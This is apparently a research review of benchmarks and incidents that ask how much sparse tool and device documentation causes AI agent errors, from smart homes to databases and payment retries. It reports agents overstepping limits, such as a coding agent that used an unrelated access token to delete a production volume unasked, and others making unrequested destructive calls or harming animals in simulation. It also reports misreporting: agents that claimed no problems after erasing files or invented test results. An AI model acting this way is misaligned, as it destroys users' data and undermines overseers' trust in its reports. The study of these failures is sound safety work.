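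The 600 tasks include questions about the home, vague complaints ("It feels too sticky here in the living room"), explicit commands, and schedules such as starting the dryer 11 minutes after the dishwasher finishes. Half the tasks are impossible, for instance because the room lacks the device needed, and the agent is supposed to explain why.

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in homes ranging from small apartments to a house with 31 rooms and 135 devices. It adds longer conversations and remembered preferences. Each model was tested in two settings. In one, it got a full account of every device and had to answer in a single step. In the other, it got a list of rooms and devices and used tools to look up the rest.

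The other two benchmarks build on SimuHome's software. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a view of the room and a sound recording. A user may say "Turn that off" while pointing at something. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a robot body. The robot can press an appliance's buttons, or a planning model can send the appliance a command over the network. All 40 tasks include a physical step such as loading a dishwasher. A washer, dishwasher, oven or microwave starts only if its door is closed, it has something inside and nothing obstructs it.

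| Benchmark | Models | Best result | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimuHome | 18 | 77% of tasks (GPT-5.1) | 36% |
| *SMH-Bench*, with lookup | 13 | 85% of tasks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% |
| OmniSmartHome | 16 | 73% of tasks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 37% |
| PAIR, complete robot | 6 | 0% of tasks | 0% |
| PAIR, planner with a flawless body | 5 | 57% of the plan (GPT-6 Luna) | 34% of the plan |

The SimuHome figures are averages over its 12 equal-sized categories. The first three benchmarks did not test today's leading models, so current error rates are probably lower.

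Agents did best when the user named a device and asked for something immediate. In SimuHome, GPT-5.1 carried out 86 percent of feasible explicit commands but only 56 percent of schedules that coordinated several appliances. In SMH-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded with 94 percent of single commands and 64 percent of automation rules. Jung and colleagues found that the same model reached the user's goal in 81 percent of cases when the user named the device, and in 57 percent when it had to identify the speaker to know what "my room" meant.

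### What the agents could look up

Agents in these homes can get much more information than the `set_power` entry provides. In SimuHome, an agent can read a device's clusters, attributes and commands, search the cluster documentation, and request the rules for controlling a condition such as humidity. Pyo and colleagues put some of those rules in their planner's instructions. One is that an air conditioner needs to be on and in cooling mode, with its fan adjusted, before it cools the room.

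The device entries in *SMH-Bench* specify allowed values precisely but are vague about how devices behave. The entry for a sample air conditioner lists five modes and a target temperature range of 18 to 30 degrees Celsius, but its text description is just "floor-standing AC", which is also its name. The format has no separate field for side effects, preconditions or how long an effect lasts.

The simulated homes also model few side effects that a device description could cover. SimuHome tracks four conditions in each room, including brightness, but does not simulate effects such as something burning or a child waking up. It has no oven, door lock or smart plug. PAIR has a cooktop but lists no physical precondition for it, such as the kind that stops an empty dishwasher from starting, so no such rule would stop a burner from heating whatever is on it. *SMH-Bench* fails an agent for changing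 a device that the task did not involve, which is the closest any of the four benchmarks comes to penalizing a side effect.

The benchmarks therefore probably understate the problem, because they give agents better documentation than many real tools provide and can't detect the accidents that thin descriptions are most likely to cause.

### A water heater that never started

*SMH-Bench* describes one failure from start to finish, in which the user asked the agent to start heating the electric water heater in a particular bathroom.

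1. The agent found the right heater, device 3981.
2. It read the schema for `start_heating`, which required three arguments: a working mode, an amount of water and a target temperature.
3. It called the tool with only the working mode, set to "quick".
4. The simulator rejected the call and returned an error about the missing arguments.
5. The run ended with the heater unchanged.

This was not a case of missing device information under the causal test, because the agent had just read all three requirements.

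A line in the description such as "use 45 degrees unless the user has a preference" might have prevented this failure, but the agent could have succeeded without it. According to the paper's summary, the user asked only to start heating, so the agent still needed a temperature and an amount. It could have asked the user or chosen ordinary values.

The rejection also kept the mistake harmless. If the temperature and the amount of water had both been optional, the device would have accepted the same call and heated the water using the manufacturer's defaults.

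### Sorting the failures

Seo and colleagues provide the most complete classification of failures. They sorted those of GPT-4.1, which performed best among the models they tested that lack extended reasoning. The table covers its 121 failures on feasible complaints, commands and schedules, and the last column shows the result of the causal test for each category.

| Type of failure | Number | Could missing device information be the cause? |
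|---|---|---|
| Device control: wrong device, wrong command or skipped step | 61 | Sometimes |
| Timing: miscalculated time or order | 21 | Rarely |
| Planning: incomplete or incorrect plan | 18 | Rarely |
| Intent: misread the user's goal | 13 | Rarely |
| Perception: wrong sensor, or a guess instead of a reading | 8 | No |

GPT-4.1 also failed 154 of the impossible tasks. It didn't notice the contradiction in 100 of these, and in 50 it noticed but responded badly, for example by turning on the living-room heat pump because the kitchen had none. The other four were mistakes by the AI judge. The agent had tools for checking the time, the devices in each room and how long an appliance would keep running, so missing device information does not explain these failures.

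That leaves 61 of 275 failures, or 22 percent, as a rough upper limit on those that missing device information could explain. The true share is almost certainly lower, because some of the 61 involved the wrong device, which is a different problem, and others were hardly errors. GPT-4.1 often had a light fade to its new brightness over two or three seconds, but the benchmark checked the brightness immediately. When Seo and colleagues waited three seconds before checking, success on feasible complaints rose from 44 to 62 percent, or nine more tasks out of 50.

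Other device-control failures involved real rules, such as needing to turn a fan on before setting its speed. Agents could look up these rules or learn them by breaking them. In more than 40 percent of the successful runs with explicit commands, the agent first made an invalid call and then used the error message to correct it.

Agents get no such help with scheduled commands. SimuHome's `schedule_workflow` tool confirms that it has stored the commands but does not check whether they will work, and the agent gets no error if one fails later. An agent that doesn't know the fan rule can therefore correct a direct command that fails, but not a scheduled one. Of GPT-4.1's 85 failures on feasible schedules, 34 were device-control errors.

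The agent's instructions included a warning about this limitation, that successful scheduling did not guarantee successful execution. But when Seo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review its schedules and inspect the home afterward, it repaired only 7 of the 85 failures. When a simulated user told it that a device was not in the expected state, it repaired 52. For schedules, a report of what went wrong may help more than a longer description, at least when the agent can still fix the problem.

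The error counts in *SMH-Bench* are harder to interpret. For four models in the lookup setting, about a quarter of the errors were invalid tool calls like the one to the water heater. Another 44 percent appear only as missing changes to the home, which could have many causes.

One case in *SMH-Bench* shows that where information is placed can affect an agent's performance, even when none is missing. A user wanted a reception room to feel warm and welcoming, with suitable lights, air conditioning and music. The agent found four lights, spent six calls inspecting devices one at a time, and had fully adjusted only one light when it exceeded its limit of ten calls. *SMH-Bench* attributes this to poor control of the interaction, which is fair, but the agent would have needed fewer calls if the initial list had included the details it was looking up.

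Larger homes also caused more errors. The agent had more devices to search and compare, although each device's entry had the same format and no less information than in smaller homes. DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate in the lookup setting fell from 86 percent in the simplest homes to 58 percent in the most complex one. For tasks that combined several operations, it fell from 81 to 14 percent.

In OmniSmartHome, the agents' main problem was choosing the wrong device. Jung and colleagues examined four models closely. When an agent misread a gesture, it chose the device nearest the speaker's hand or body about half the time. Agents also guessed the source of a sound from what usually makes it, and attributed a refrigerator's alarm to a microwave without checking either appliance. When the speaker faced the camera, three of the models got left and right wrong in more than 70 percent of cases. Better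 device descriptions would not prevent most of these errors.

When the user named the device, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it in 95 percent of cases but achieved the goal in only 81 percent. People who attempted the same tasks had nearly the same results, 98 and 82 percent, so the cause of the gap may lie partly in the tasks or the controls rather than in the models. Clearer device information might narrow this gap, but Jung and colleagues did not test this.

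In PAIR, most robots failed before a device description could matter. Even when the robots had a correct plan and correct network commands, more than 90 percent of failed attempts ended at moving around, picking something up or handling a door. When Pyo and colleagues replaced the robot's body with one that never failed, the remaining errors came from the planner. Based on its percentages, GPT-6 Luna failed 21 of 40 attempts. Five of these ended at operating a device, and the rest at steps such as placing an object or opening a door.

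### Whether any study changed only the description

None of the four did, so the share of smart-home errors that thin descriptions cause has not been measured.

*SMH-Bench*, an apparent exception, compares how models perform when they have every device's details from the start and when they must look them up. Eleven of the 13 models did better with lookup, two of them by less than half a point. The lookup setting also let models act in stages and see the result of each call, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the device details.

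In a side experiment on whether planners prefer the button or the network command, Pyo and colleagues varied a single stated fact. They told each planner that a network command and its reply would take 0.4, 4 or 16 seconds, and kept the requests and camera positions the same. GPT-6 Luna chose the network in 31 percent of cases with the shortest delay and 17 percent with the longest. For the other planners they report, the share changed by less than 8 percentage points. The experiment measured preferences, not errors, but it suggests that such facts have little effect on some models' choices even when they are provided.

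The closest available estimate is the 22 percent ceiling from SimuHome, which applies to one 2025 model in a well-documented home with almost no side effects. Newer models can probably infer more for themselves, which would lower the share, but real hubs may pass on much less information, which would raise it. Thin descriptions are probably a minor cause of failure for ordinary requests about familiar appliances. For side effects such as a scorched curtain, these benchmarks provide no basis for an estimate.

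### Dangers in plain view

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark of 91 scenes in which a simulated robot arm gets an instruction it cannot carry out safely. In one, the arm is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. The camera shows every hazard from the start, so the agent has the relevant fact, and the only safe response is to refuse.

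The researchers tested 12 models that could see the scene and direct the arm. They also asked each model, without giving it control of the arm, whether the same instruction would be risky to carry out. The table shows six of the 12 models. In the remaining runs, the agent neither refused because of the danger nor caused harm, usually because it failed at the task.

| Model | Judged the instruction risky | Refused as unsafe when in control | Caused harm when in control |
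|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| All twelve | 87.3% | 27.3% | 37.4% |

GPT-6 Astra recognized that closing the microwave near the cat was risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat but still hit the cat.

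Chang and colleagues sorted the 1,224 harmful runs by what the agent wrote while it was acting. In 49 percent, the agent never mentioned the victim or never described the source of danger as a hazard. In 26 percent, it mentioned both correctly but showed no sign of seeing a danger. In 16 percent, it saw a danger and went ahead, and in 9 percent it got the facts wrong, for example by assuming a lit stove was off. One agent put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which avoided a collision but created a risk of poisoning.

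Agents missed the hazard in 70 percent of the harmful runs where no living being was at risk, compared with 15 to 17 percent of those with a baby or a kitten. A blanket on a heater would be an example of a hazard that puts no living being at risk.

These rates don't apply to ordinary homes, because Chang and colleagues designed every hazardous task so that completing it would be harmful. Their simulator checks only for dangerous arrangements, such as a tissue box on a lit burner, and does not simulate the fire. But the results do show that an agent can have all the facts it needs and still cause harm. Adding "do not cover" to a heater's description would give the agent a fact it lacked, but many agents might still switch on the heater under a blanket they could see.

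When the researchers added a reminder that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings, refusals rose from 27.3 to 36.6 percent and harm fell from 37.4 to 30.4 percent. The agents had already been told that everything in the images was real, so the reminder added little new information and presumably drew their attention to something they had overlooked. A sentence about hazards in a device description could work in the same way, so an experiment would have to separate the effect of drawing attention from the effect of the information itself.

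### An experiment that would measure the share

SimuHome would be a good starting point because the same initial state and the same actions always produce the same outcome, so any variation between repeated runs would come from the model. It would first need some side effects. Seo and colleagues suggest a limit on the home's total power use that shuts off every device when the agent exceeds it. Another could be a heater whose safety timer restarts with each "on" command.

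They would then write four versions of each device's entry:

- *Thin*: names, commands and data types.
- *Full*: the same, plus the device's effects, how long they last, what must be true beforehand and how to undo them.
- *Padded*: the thin entry with irrelevant facts, such as color and warranty, to match the length of the full one.
- *Reminder*: the thin entry with general advice to consider what a device might affect, also at the same length.

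Everything else would stay the same, except that the documentation search would have to match the version being tested, or the agent could find the missing facts there. Agents should still be able to read the state of the home and question the user, as they can in a real house, and the researchers should record how often they do. Some tasks should not depend on the added facts, to show whether the longer entry itself causes errors.

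The relative drop in errors from the thin version to the full one would give the share of errors caused by thin descriptions, with the padded version as the control for length. The reminder version would show how much an agent improves without new facts about the device. In separate runs, the researchers could ask the agent to predict what each call would change. They should not ask this in the main runs, because the question might make the agent more careful.

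If 20 percent of runs went wrong with thin entries and 14 percent with full ones, the experiment would need about 600 independent runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. SimuHome has only 50 tasks in each category. The researchers would also need a sample of the entries that popular smart-home hubs give to agents, because a result for the thinnest possible entry applies only to hubs that provide nothing better.

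## Destructive calls nobody asked for

The smart-home benchmarks simulate too few side effects to show how often agents do damage while finishing a task. Tests with simulated software services come closer. In an early one, ToolEmu (2023), Ruan and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools so that they could look for risky actions without endangering a real system, but the results depend on what that model makes up. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) instead replay an agent's calls in the eight simulated services that BFCL uses for longer conversations, and count the destructive calls by fixed rules. They first had to decide which of the services' 128 functions are destructive, which is surprisingly hard.

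### Four opinions on what is destructive

Kovalenko and Redchych call a function destructive if it moves money, reaches other people, removes or replaces data, or has a physical effect. The last criterion is broader than the definition used so far, which excludes physical actions that are easily reversed. Read literally, their definition would count switching on a lamp as destructive.

The two researchers and two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, labeled the functions without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on 38 of the 49 functions that change anything. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for those 49. On three functions the people took one side and the models the other:

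- `echo`, which can overwrite a file's contents. The models called it destructive and the people did not.
- `rmdir`, which removes an empty directory. The people called it destructive and the models did not.
- `create_ticket`, which files a support ticket. The models counted this as reaching other people and the people did not.

All of these are defensible. Nobody loses data with an empty directory, and support staff expect tickets, but reading a ticket takes somebody's time and can't be undone.

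A different disagreement matters more for agents that control physical devices such as heaters. One of the services controls a car, and ten of its functions change the car's state. Only one of the four annotators marked any of these as destructive, choosing pressing the brake, releasing it and applying the parking brake. The other three apparently thought about deletion, messages and money, and much less about physical effects.

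The two models come from the same company and agreed on 48 of the 49 functions, so a majority vote would have given one shared opinion too much weight. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore counted a function as destructive if any annotator did, which gave 24 destructive functions. This choice greatly affects the totals. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls by the first author's labels and 201 by the final ones, mostly because of `echo` and `mv`, which moves a file and so removes it from its old location. The ranking of models hardly changed, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any count of a model's destructive calls.

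Whether a call can be undone also depends on the system that receives it, so a label saying that dropping a table is irreversible can be right for one database and wrong for another. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open models tasks on nine database systems. With default settings, agents using Apache Cassandra destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials, but all the records could be recovered because Cassandra saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. With MySQL, the loss was permanent in 66 of 432 trials, though the experimenters had cleared a log that might have allowed some recovery.

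### Running a function to see what it changes

Apart from destructiveness, Kovalenko and Redchych inferred the effects by experiment. For each function, the procedure was roughly this:

1. Record the complete state of the simulated service.
2. Call the function.
3. Record the state again and compare.
4. Make the same call a second time and compare once more.

They classed a function as a write when at least one successful call altered the state, and as a read when none did. They counted a write as idempotent when the second, identical call never made a further difference. The researchers also noted which parts of the state changed. They took calls from BFCL's reference solutions and from 4,388 logged conversations, and made 2,041 successful test calls of their own from a range of starting states.

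Sixteen of the writes were not idempotent, which is sometimes hard to guess from a function's name. Deleting a file is idempotent because the second attempt fails harmlessly, but copying one is not. Each `cd ..` call goes up another level, so it is not idempotent either, though moving into a named folder is. The researchers had made mistakes when labeling such functions by hand in earlier work.

State comparison also produced candidates for the destructive label, such as functions that removed an entry, changed a balance or put something in another person's inbox. But it detects only changes that the simulator models. In the simulator, placing a stock order does not reduce the account balance, and `contact_customer_support` changes nothing, although three of the four annotators marked it as destructive. For the heater, the method would correctly find that `set_power` changes the switch, but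 it would find the scorched curtain only if the simulator included curtains.

### Extra calls that cost nothing

After every turn, BFCL's official check compares the state of each service with the state that a reference solution leaves, and checks that the agent's results include the reference's. Extra calls don't cause a failure if both conditions still hold, so an agent can delete a file, recreate it and still pass.

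None of the 128 function descriptions includes a statement that a call deletes, sends or pays. The benchmark also discourages caution. In the basic set of tasks, the reference solution makes a destructive call in 322 of 734 turns, always without confirmation. The user is a script that doesn't answer questions, so an agent that stops to ask before deleting something fails the turn.

Kovalenko and Redchych added a stricter score, "effect safety". To pass, a conversation must satisfy the official check, contain no destructive calls beyond those in the reference, and repeat no non-idempotent writes. The table shows the percentage of conversations that passed each check for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model that led the official ranking.

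| Tasks | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, official | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, effect safety | Claude Sonnet 5.5, official | Claude Sonnet 5.5, effect safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 77.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 69.0 |
| Function missing | 72.0 | 50.0 | 66.5 | 55.5 |
| Parameter missing | 64.5 | 47.5 | 55.5 | 49.0 |
| Long context | 67.0 | 54.5 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Average | 70.1 | 53.6 | 64.9 | 59.1 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B beats Sonnet on every set of tasks by the official score but falls behind on all of them by the stricter one. In the 200 basic conversations, it made 48 destructive calls that nobody had requested, compared with Sonnet's 17. Its score on the basic tasks drops by 14.0 to 14.5 points under the stricter scoring, depending on which annotator's labels are used, so the dispute over labels doesn't explain the drop.

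The drop sounds worse than it is. Every conversation that lost its pass had still ended in a state that satisfied the official check, so the extra calls left no damage that the check could detect. In a real service, a recreated file may lose its history or permissions, but many of these calls would probably be harmless there too.

The tasks with a missing function are more worrying. The function the agent needs is unavailable for one turn, so the agent should make no call, but models often used a destructive function instead. In these 200 conversations, the smaller xLAM model made 129 unrequested destructive calls. IBM's Granite-3.2-8B made 118 and passed only 1 percent of the conversations. When a parameter was missing, Hammer2.1-7B made 152 such calls. Some of these agents may have misunderstood what the substitute function does, but it seems more likely that they were trained to answer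 every request with a call. If so, a fuller description of the substitute wouldn't have taught them when to make no call.

This design cannot show that thin descriptions cause destructive calls. All the models read equally thin descriptions, and none was tested with full descriptions of each function's effects. Adding short effect hints made no measurable difference. Names such as `rm` and `send_message` also indicate the effect, so the third premise of the causal argument, that the agent can't infer the missing fact, is often false.

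### Asking for permission

In further runs, Kovalenko and Redchych replaced the silent user with a script that could answer questions. When the agent proposed a destructive action, the script approved it if the reference included the same action, and otherwise rejected it and repeated the request.

Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points on the official score, but mostly by asking for clarification. Across the four task sets, 712 conversations require at least one destructive call. Haiku completed six of them with every destructive call confirmed, Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed one that way, and the other models completed none. Sonnet attempted only the 178 in the basic set. Haiku received a "yes" before 53 of its 1,402 destructive calls, or 3.8 percent. Qwen3-8B received a "yes" 38 times, but made the approved call after only 11 of them and made no call after 15.

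These figures show that agents rarely ask for confirmation by default, but not every call made without asking is reckless. Nobody had told the agents to confirm anything, and in most of these turns the user had just requested the action. Few people would want an agent to ask whether it should send a message they had just told it to send. Confirmation is much more useful when the destructive step was the agent's own idea.

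### The wrong Sophia Silva

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* is a better test of whether missing information causes unwanted actions, because it varies only what a search reveals. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva, but two people with that name have reservations, so the agent should ask which one the user means. The table shows how often agents went ahead with this and 15 similar irreversible requests. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

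| What the agent could see | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with the limit stated in the tool description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with a warning in the search result | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

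When the search hid the second record, even the best models acted almost as if it didn't exist, which the causal argument predicts. In the third row, the tool description correctly stated that the search returns only the first match. This made no difference to the earlier agents and stopped the newest ones only some of the time. A similar warning next to the result worked much better on the newest models, though it also made them hesitate when there was only one record.

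The same researchers then added to a retail benchmark a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. The benchmark's lookup function returns the first match without indicating that there are others. When the other customer came first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. No agent changed the wrong account when the right customer came first. The researchers also tried a lookup that required a street address before returning an account. This prevented changes to the wrong account as long as the user gave the right street, and agents completed 66.5 percent of tasks, compared with 66.0 percent when there was only one customer.

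The omission clearly caused the destructive calls here, but this case is weak evidence of how often that happens, because no two customers in the original benchmark shared a name and zip code. The missing fact was also about the data rather than what the function does, so a description could at most have warned that the search might leave something out.

### Damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing their access to files. It excludes cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 207 describe actual harm or a demonstrated attack, and the rest describe weaknesses.

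In the reports of harm and attacks that include the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of cases. In one of these, it announced that there had been no problems right after erasing a file. The agent recognized the damage and apologized in 21 percent of cases, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11 percent. In the reports that include whether the files were recovered, 40 percent of cases involved at least some permanent loss.

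These percentages can't be turned into a rate, because people post about a wiped drive and not about the many sessions that went well. They may also be more likely to post if the agent seemed oblivious. The collection does show that agents often fail to notice damage, which is sometimes serious.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the causes into faults in the model, the software around it and the user's review, and many reports have more than one cause. The model pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports, went beyond the scope of the task in 50, ignored an explicit instruction in 38 and used a tool incorrectly in 27. There is no category for a tool description that left out an effect, and one would have been hard to apply because the tool is often a *shell*, which runs whatever command the agent types. Like `execute_sql`, a shell takes a single string, and its effects depend almost entirely on that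 string and the files it touches. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because it didn't escape the `~`, which a capable model should know to do without being told.

Other commands are impossible to judge from their text. Zhong and colleagues built 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as running a formatter, also deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, left the damage in place in ten of them. In the other, it asked the user before proceeding. The researchers then ran it on a filesystem that listed every changed file after each command and let the agent restore the previous state. Without being told to look for damage, the agent noticed and reversed it in eight projects. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. In one of these, a deployment script deleted the project's source folder, and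 the agent took this for a normal part of deployment.

The eight reversals suggest that in those cases the agent had let the damage stand because it didn't know about it, not because it didn't care. There were only 11 tasks, though, and the new filesystem gave the agent both the information and an easy way to act on it. In three of the 11 projects, the harmful lines were in a single short script, and the agent could have found them by reading the script before running it.

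### One call to Railway

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, tells the story as the company's founder, and Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, tells it for Railway, the hosting company. Crane was angry enough to have contacted lawyers, but the two accounts agree on the main events:

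1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. It ran into credentials that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account.
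4. It sent Railway one request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID as the only argument.
5. Railway deleted the volume immediately. It held the production database, and its backups disappeared from view as well.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the ID was shared between environments. This is weak evidence of what went wrong because, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, a model generates such a confession from patterns in its training data and the conversation. Neither account settles whether the two environments shared the volume or the agent had the ID of the wrong volume.

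The documentation was thin. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warns that the call permanently deletes the volume and all its data, but the warning doesn't mention backups or other environments. A separate page, Railway's *Backups*, includes in a list of caveats that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The dashboard added to the confusion, because a volume deleted there could be restored for 48 hours. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* having deleted the wrong production volume with the same call, and asked whether the data could be recovered. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

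Even so, thin documentation is at most part of the cause. The agent knew it was deleting something, and the published warning made clear that deletion was permanent. By the causal test, the fourth premise fails, because the agent could have found out more before acting. It could have asked Crane or used the read-only queries documented on the same page, which list a project's volumes and give the details of a volume in a particular environment. By its own account, the agent hadn't read the documentation on how volumes work across environments. If so, it wouldn't have read a better page either. And if the deletion had affected only staging, it would still have been a destructive call that nobody asked for. A fuller description might have limited the damage. If the token or the request had come with a notice that this volume held production data and all its backups, the agent might have stopped,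 but a single incident can't show whether it would have.

The data was recovered. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery on April 27. Railway has since changed the API so that a deletion can be undone for 48 hours, as it can in the dashboard. This protects customers whose agents guess wrong, whether or not the agents have read any documentation.

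Agents also confused staging with production in experiments by Kaya and colleagues. In one system, Valkey, the production data was in database 0, where every connection starts, and staging was in database 1. When asked to clean up or reset staging, agents sent the command that empties the current database without first switching to database 1, which emptied production in 23 trials. In 15 others, they used a command that empties every database. The agents' instructions had identified which database was which, so missing information about the layout did not cause the mistake. When the experimenters withdrew permission for both commands, the share of trials in which original Valkey records were lost fell from 11 percent to zero.

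## Calls whose outcome is unknown

The PocketOS agent got a reply when it deleted the wrong volume, but sometimes an agent gets no reply. Suppose an agent tells a bank to pay a supplier's $500 invoice, and the connection fails before a confirmation arrives. The request may never have reached the bank, the bank may have made the payment but the confirmation was lost, or the request may still be in a queue and go through a minute later. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases.

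*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) works out the result of each response. Its tasks involve software projects, such as publishing a release, but the same logic applies to a payment. The table shows how many payments the supplier receives.

| Agent's next step | Request never ran | Request still in the queue | Payment made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
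| Don't repeat it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat it with its original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a key, the agent should repeat the request if the original never ran and never will, but not otherwise. It can't tell from the timeout which is the case, so this is operational ambiguity in Wang's sense, and better reasoning can't resolve it. To be sure of paying exactly once, the agent needs either a status check or a safe way to repeat the request.

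### When checking is not enough

The obvious remedy is to look at the bank's list of payments. This works if the payment has gone through and the list is up to date. It fails if the request is still in the queue, because the list then looks the same as if the request had never arrived. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved that no strategy based on checking alone can get around this. The argument compares two situations:

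1. The original request never runs. An agent that always finishes the job has to repeat the request at some point, say within a time T of the timeout.
2. The original request runs after a delay δ, where δ > T + λ and λ is the time the list takes to show a new payment. Until the agent repeats the request, every check gives the same result as in the other situation, so the agent repeats it here too. The original then goes through as well, and the supplier receives two payments.

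The one exception is when the bank guarantees that no request takes longer than two minutes. The agent can then wait two minutes, allow time for the list to update, check it, and decide safely. A tool description could easily include such a limit, but according to Li, few services document one.

### A label that makes repetition safe

An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets the server recognize a repeat. With a key, the invoice payment could go like this:

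1. The agent sends "pay invoice 318, $500" with the key `inv-318`. The bank makes the payment and stores the key with the result. The confirmation gets lost.
2. The agent sends the same request with the same key. The bank finds the key in its records, makes no second payment and returns the stored confirmation.

If the original request never arrived, the bank doesn't recognize the key and makes the payment now. If the original is still in the queue, the bank treats the two as one request. The agent doesn't need to know which of these happened, because repeating the request is safe in every case.

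This protection works only if the agent attaches the key to its first attempt, because a key can't protect an earlier request that lacked one. The agent must also reuse the same key with the same details when it retries. Li's simulated billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, returns an error if a known key arrives with a different amount. The server must also still have the key on record, and Liu and colleagues set that period to 24 hours in their tests. The tool description should state these rules and say that the tool accepts a key, because an agent can't be expected to guess either.

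A misleading label can lead a model into error even when it has all the rules. Liu and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models how the keys worked, including that a different key gives no protection, and which key the original request had used. They then added a line with a second, useless key. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the request with the right key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the useless key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When they labelled it "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. The other two models, Sol and Terra, always chose correctly. The researchers had turned extended reasoning off and used only four tasks, so Luna may do better in normal use.

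### How often agents duplicate an action

Li measured duplicates in 25,930 runs with nine models. The agents worked in a simulated company, where they published posts, charged customers, sent emails and started software deployments. A program injected faults and recorded every action that took effect. Only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed a key accepted one, while in a second version of the company all eleven did.

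This study's rates of 56 and 74 percent apply to the six strongest models and to two particular faults, so they are not general rates of repeated actions. The table shows how often each fault led to a duplicate. Its last two columns cover four models, three of which are among the six.

| What happened to the request | Six strongest models | Four models, few keys | Four models, keys everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
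| It ran, but the agent saw a timeout | 0.5% | 9% | 4% |
| It ran, but the agent saw a server error | 8% | 21% | 6% |
| It ran 90 seconds late, after a timeout | 56% | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 74% | 7% |

The strongest models handle an ordinary lost confirmation almost perfectly because they check before repeating the call. Two weaker models produced duplicates in 18 percent of those runs. In the runs behind the 74 percent figure, the network delivered one request twice and the agent got a normal success message. The agent made no mistake there, and only a key sent in advance could have helped.

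The 56 percent does involve the agent's decision. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release exactly once on LinkedIn. When its post timed out, it checked the list of posts, didn't find the announcement and posted again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so the agent published the announcement twice even though it had followed good practice. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault and asked the on-call operator instead, and only one post appeared.

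Waiting did not reliably prevent duplicates. In 123 runs the agent waited at least a minute before repeating a late request, and every one of them ended in a duplicate. The agents nearly always waited as long as the tool description said a listing could take to update, but they counted from the error because they didn't know when the request would run. When Li had software enforce a two-minute wait, 99 percent of runs avoided duplicates, but this depended on the delay being 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait succeeded in only 84 percent of runs. When software attached a key to every write, 94 percent succeeded, and the average run took a minute and a half.

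Across all the faults in the four-model comparison, making keys available everywhere reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. The agents used the keys in 98 percent of runs without being told to. They repeated a late request with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from 56 repeats of requests first sent without a key and two repeats for which the agent had made up a new key.

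These experiments also tested tool descriptions directly. In 216 matched runs, Li removed every statement about how quickly listings update, and duplicates rose from 22 to 34 percent. The missing text therefore accounts for a net 35 percent of the duplicates in the runs without it. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent did not reduce duplicates (24 percent), presumably because the models could already predict that publishing a post twice creates two posts. They could not infer that a particular listing ran up to three minutes behind.

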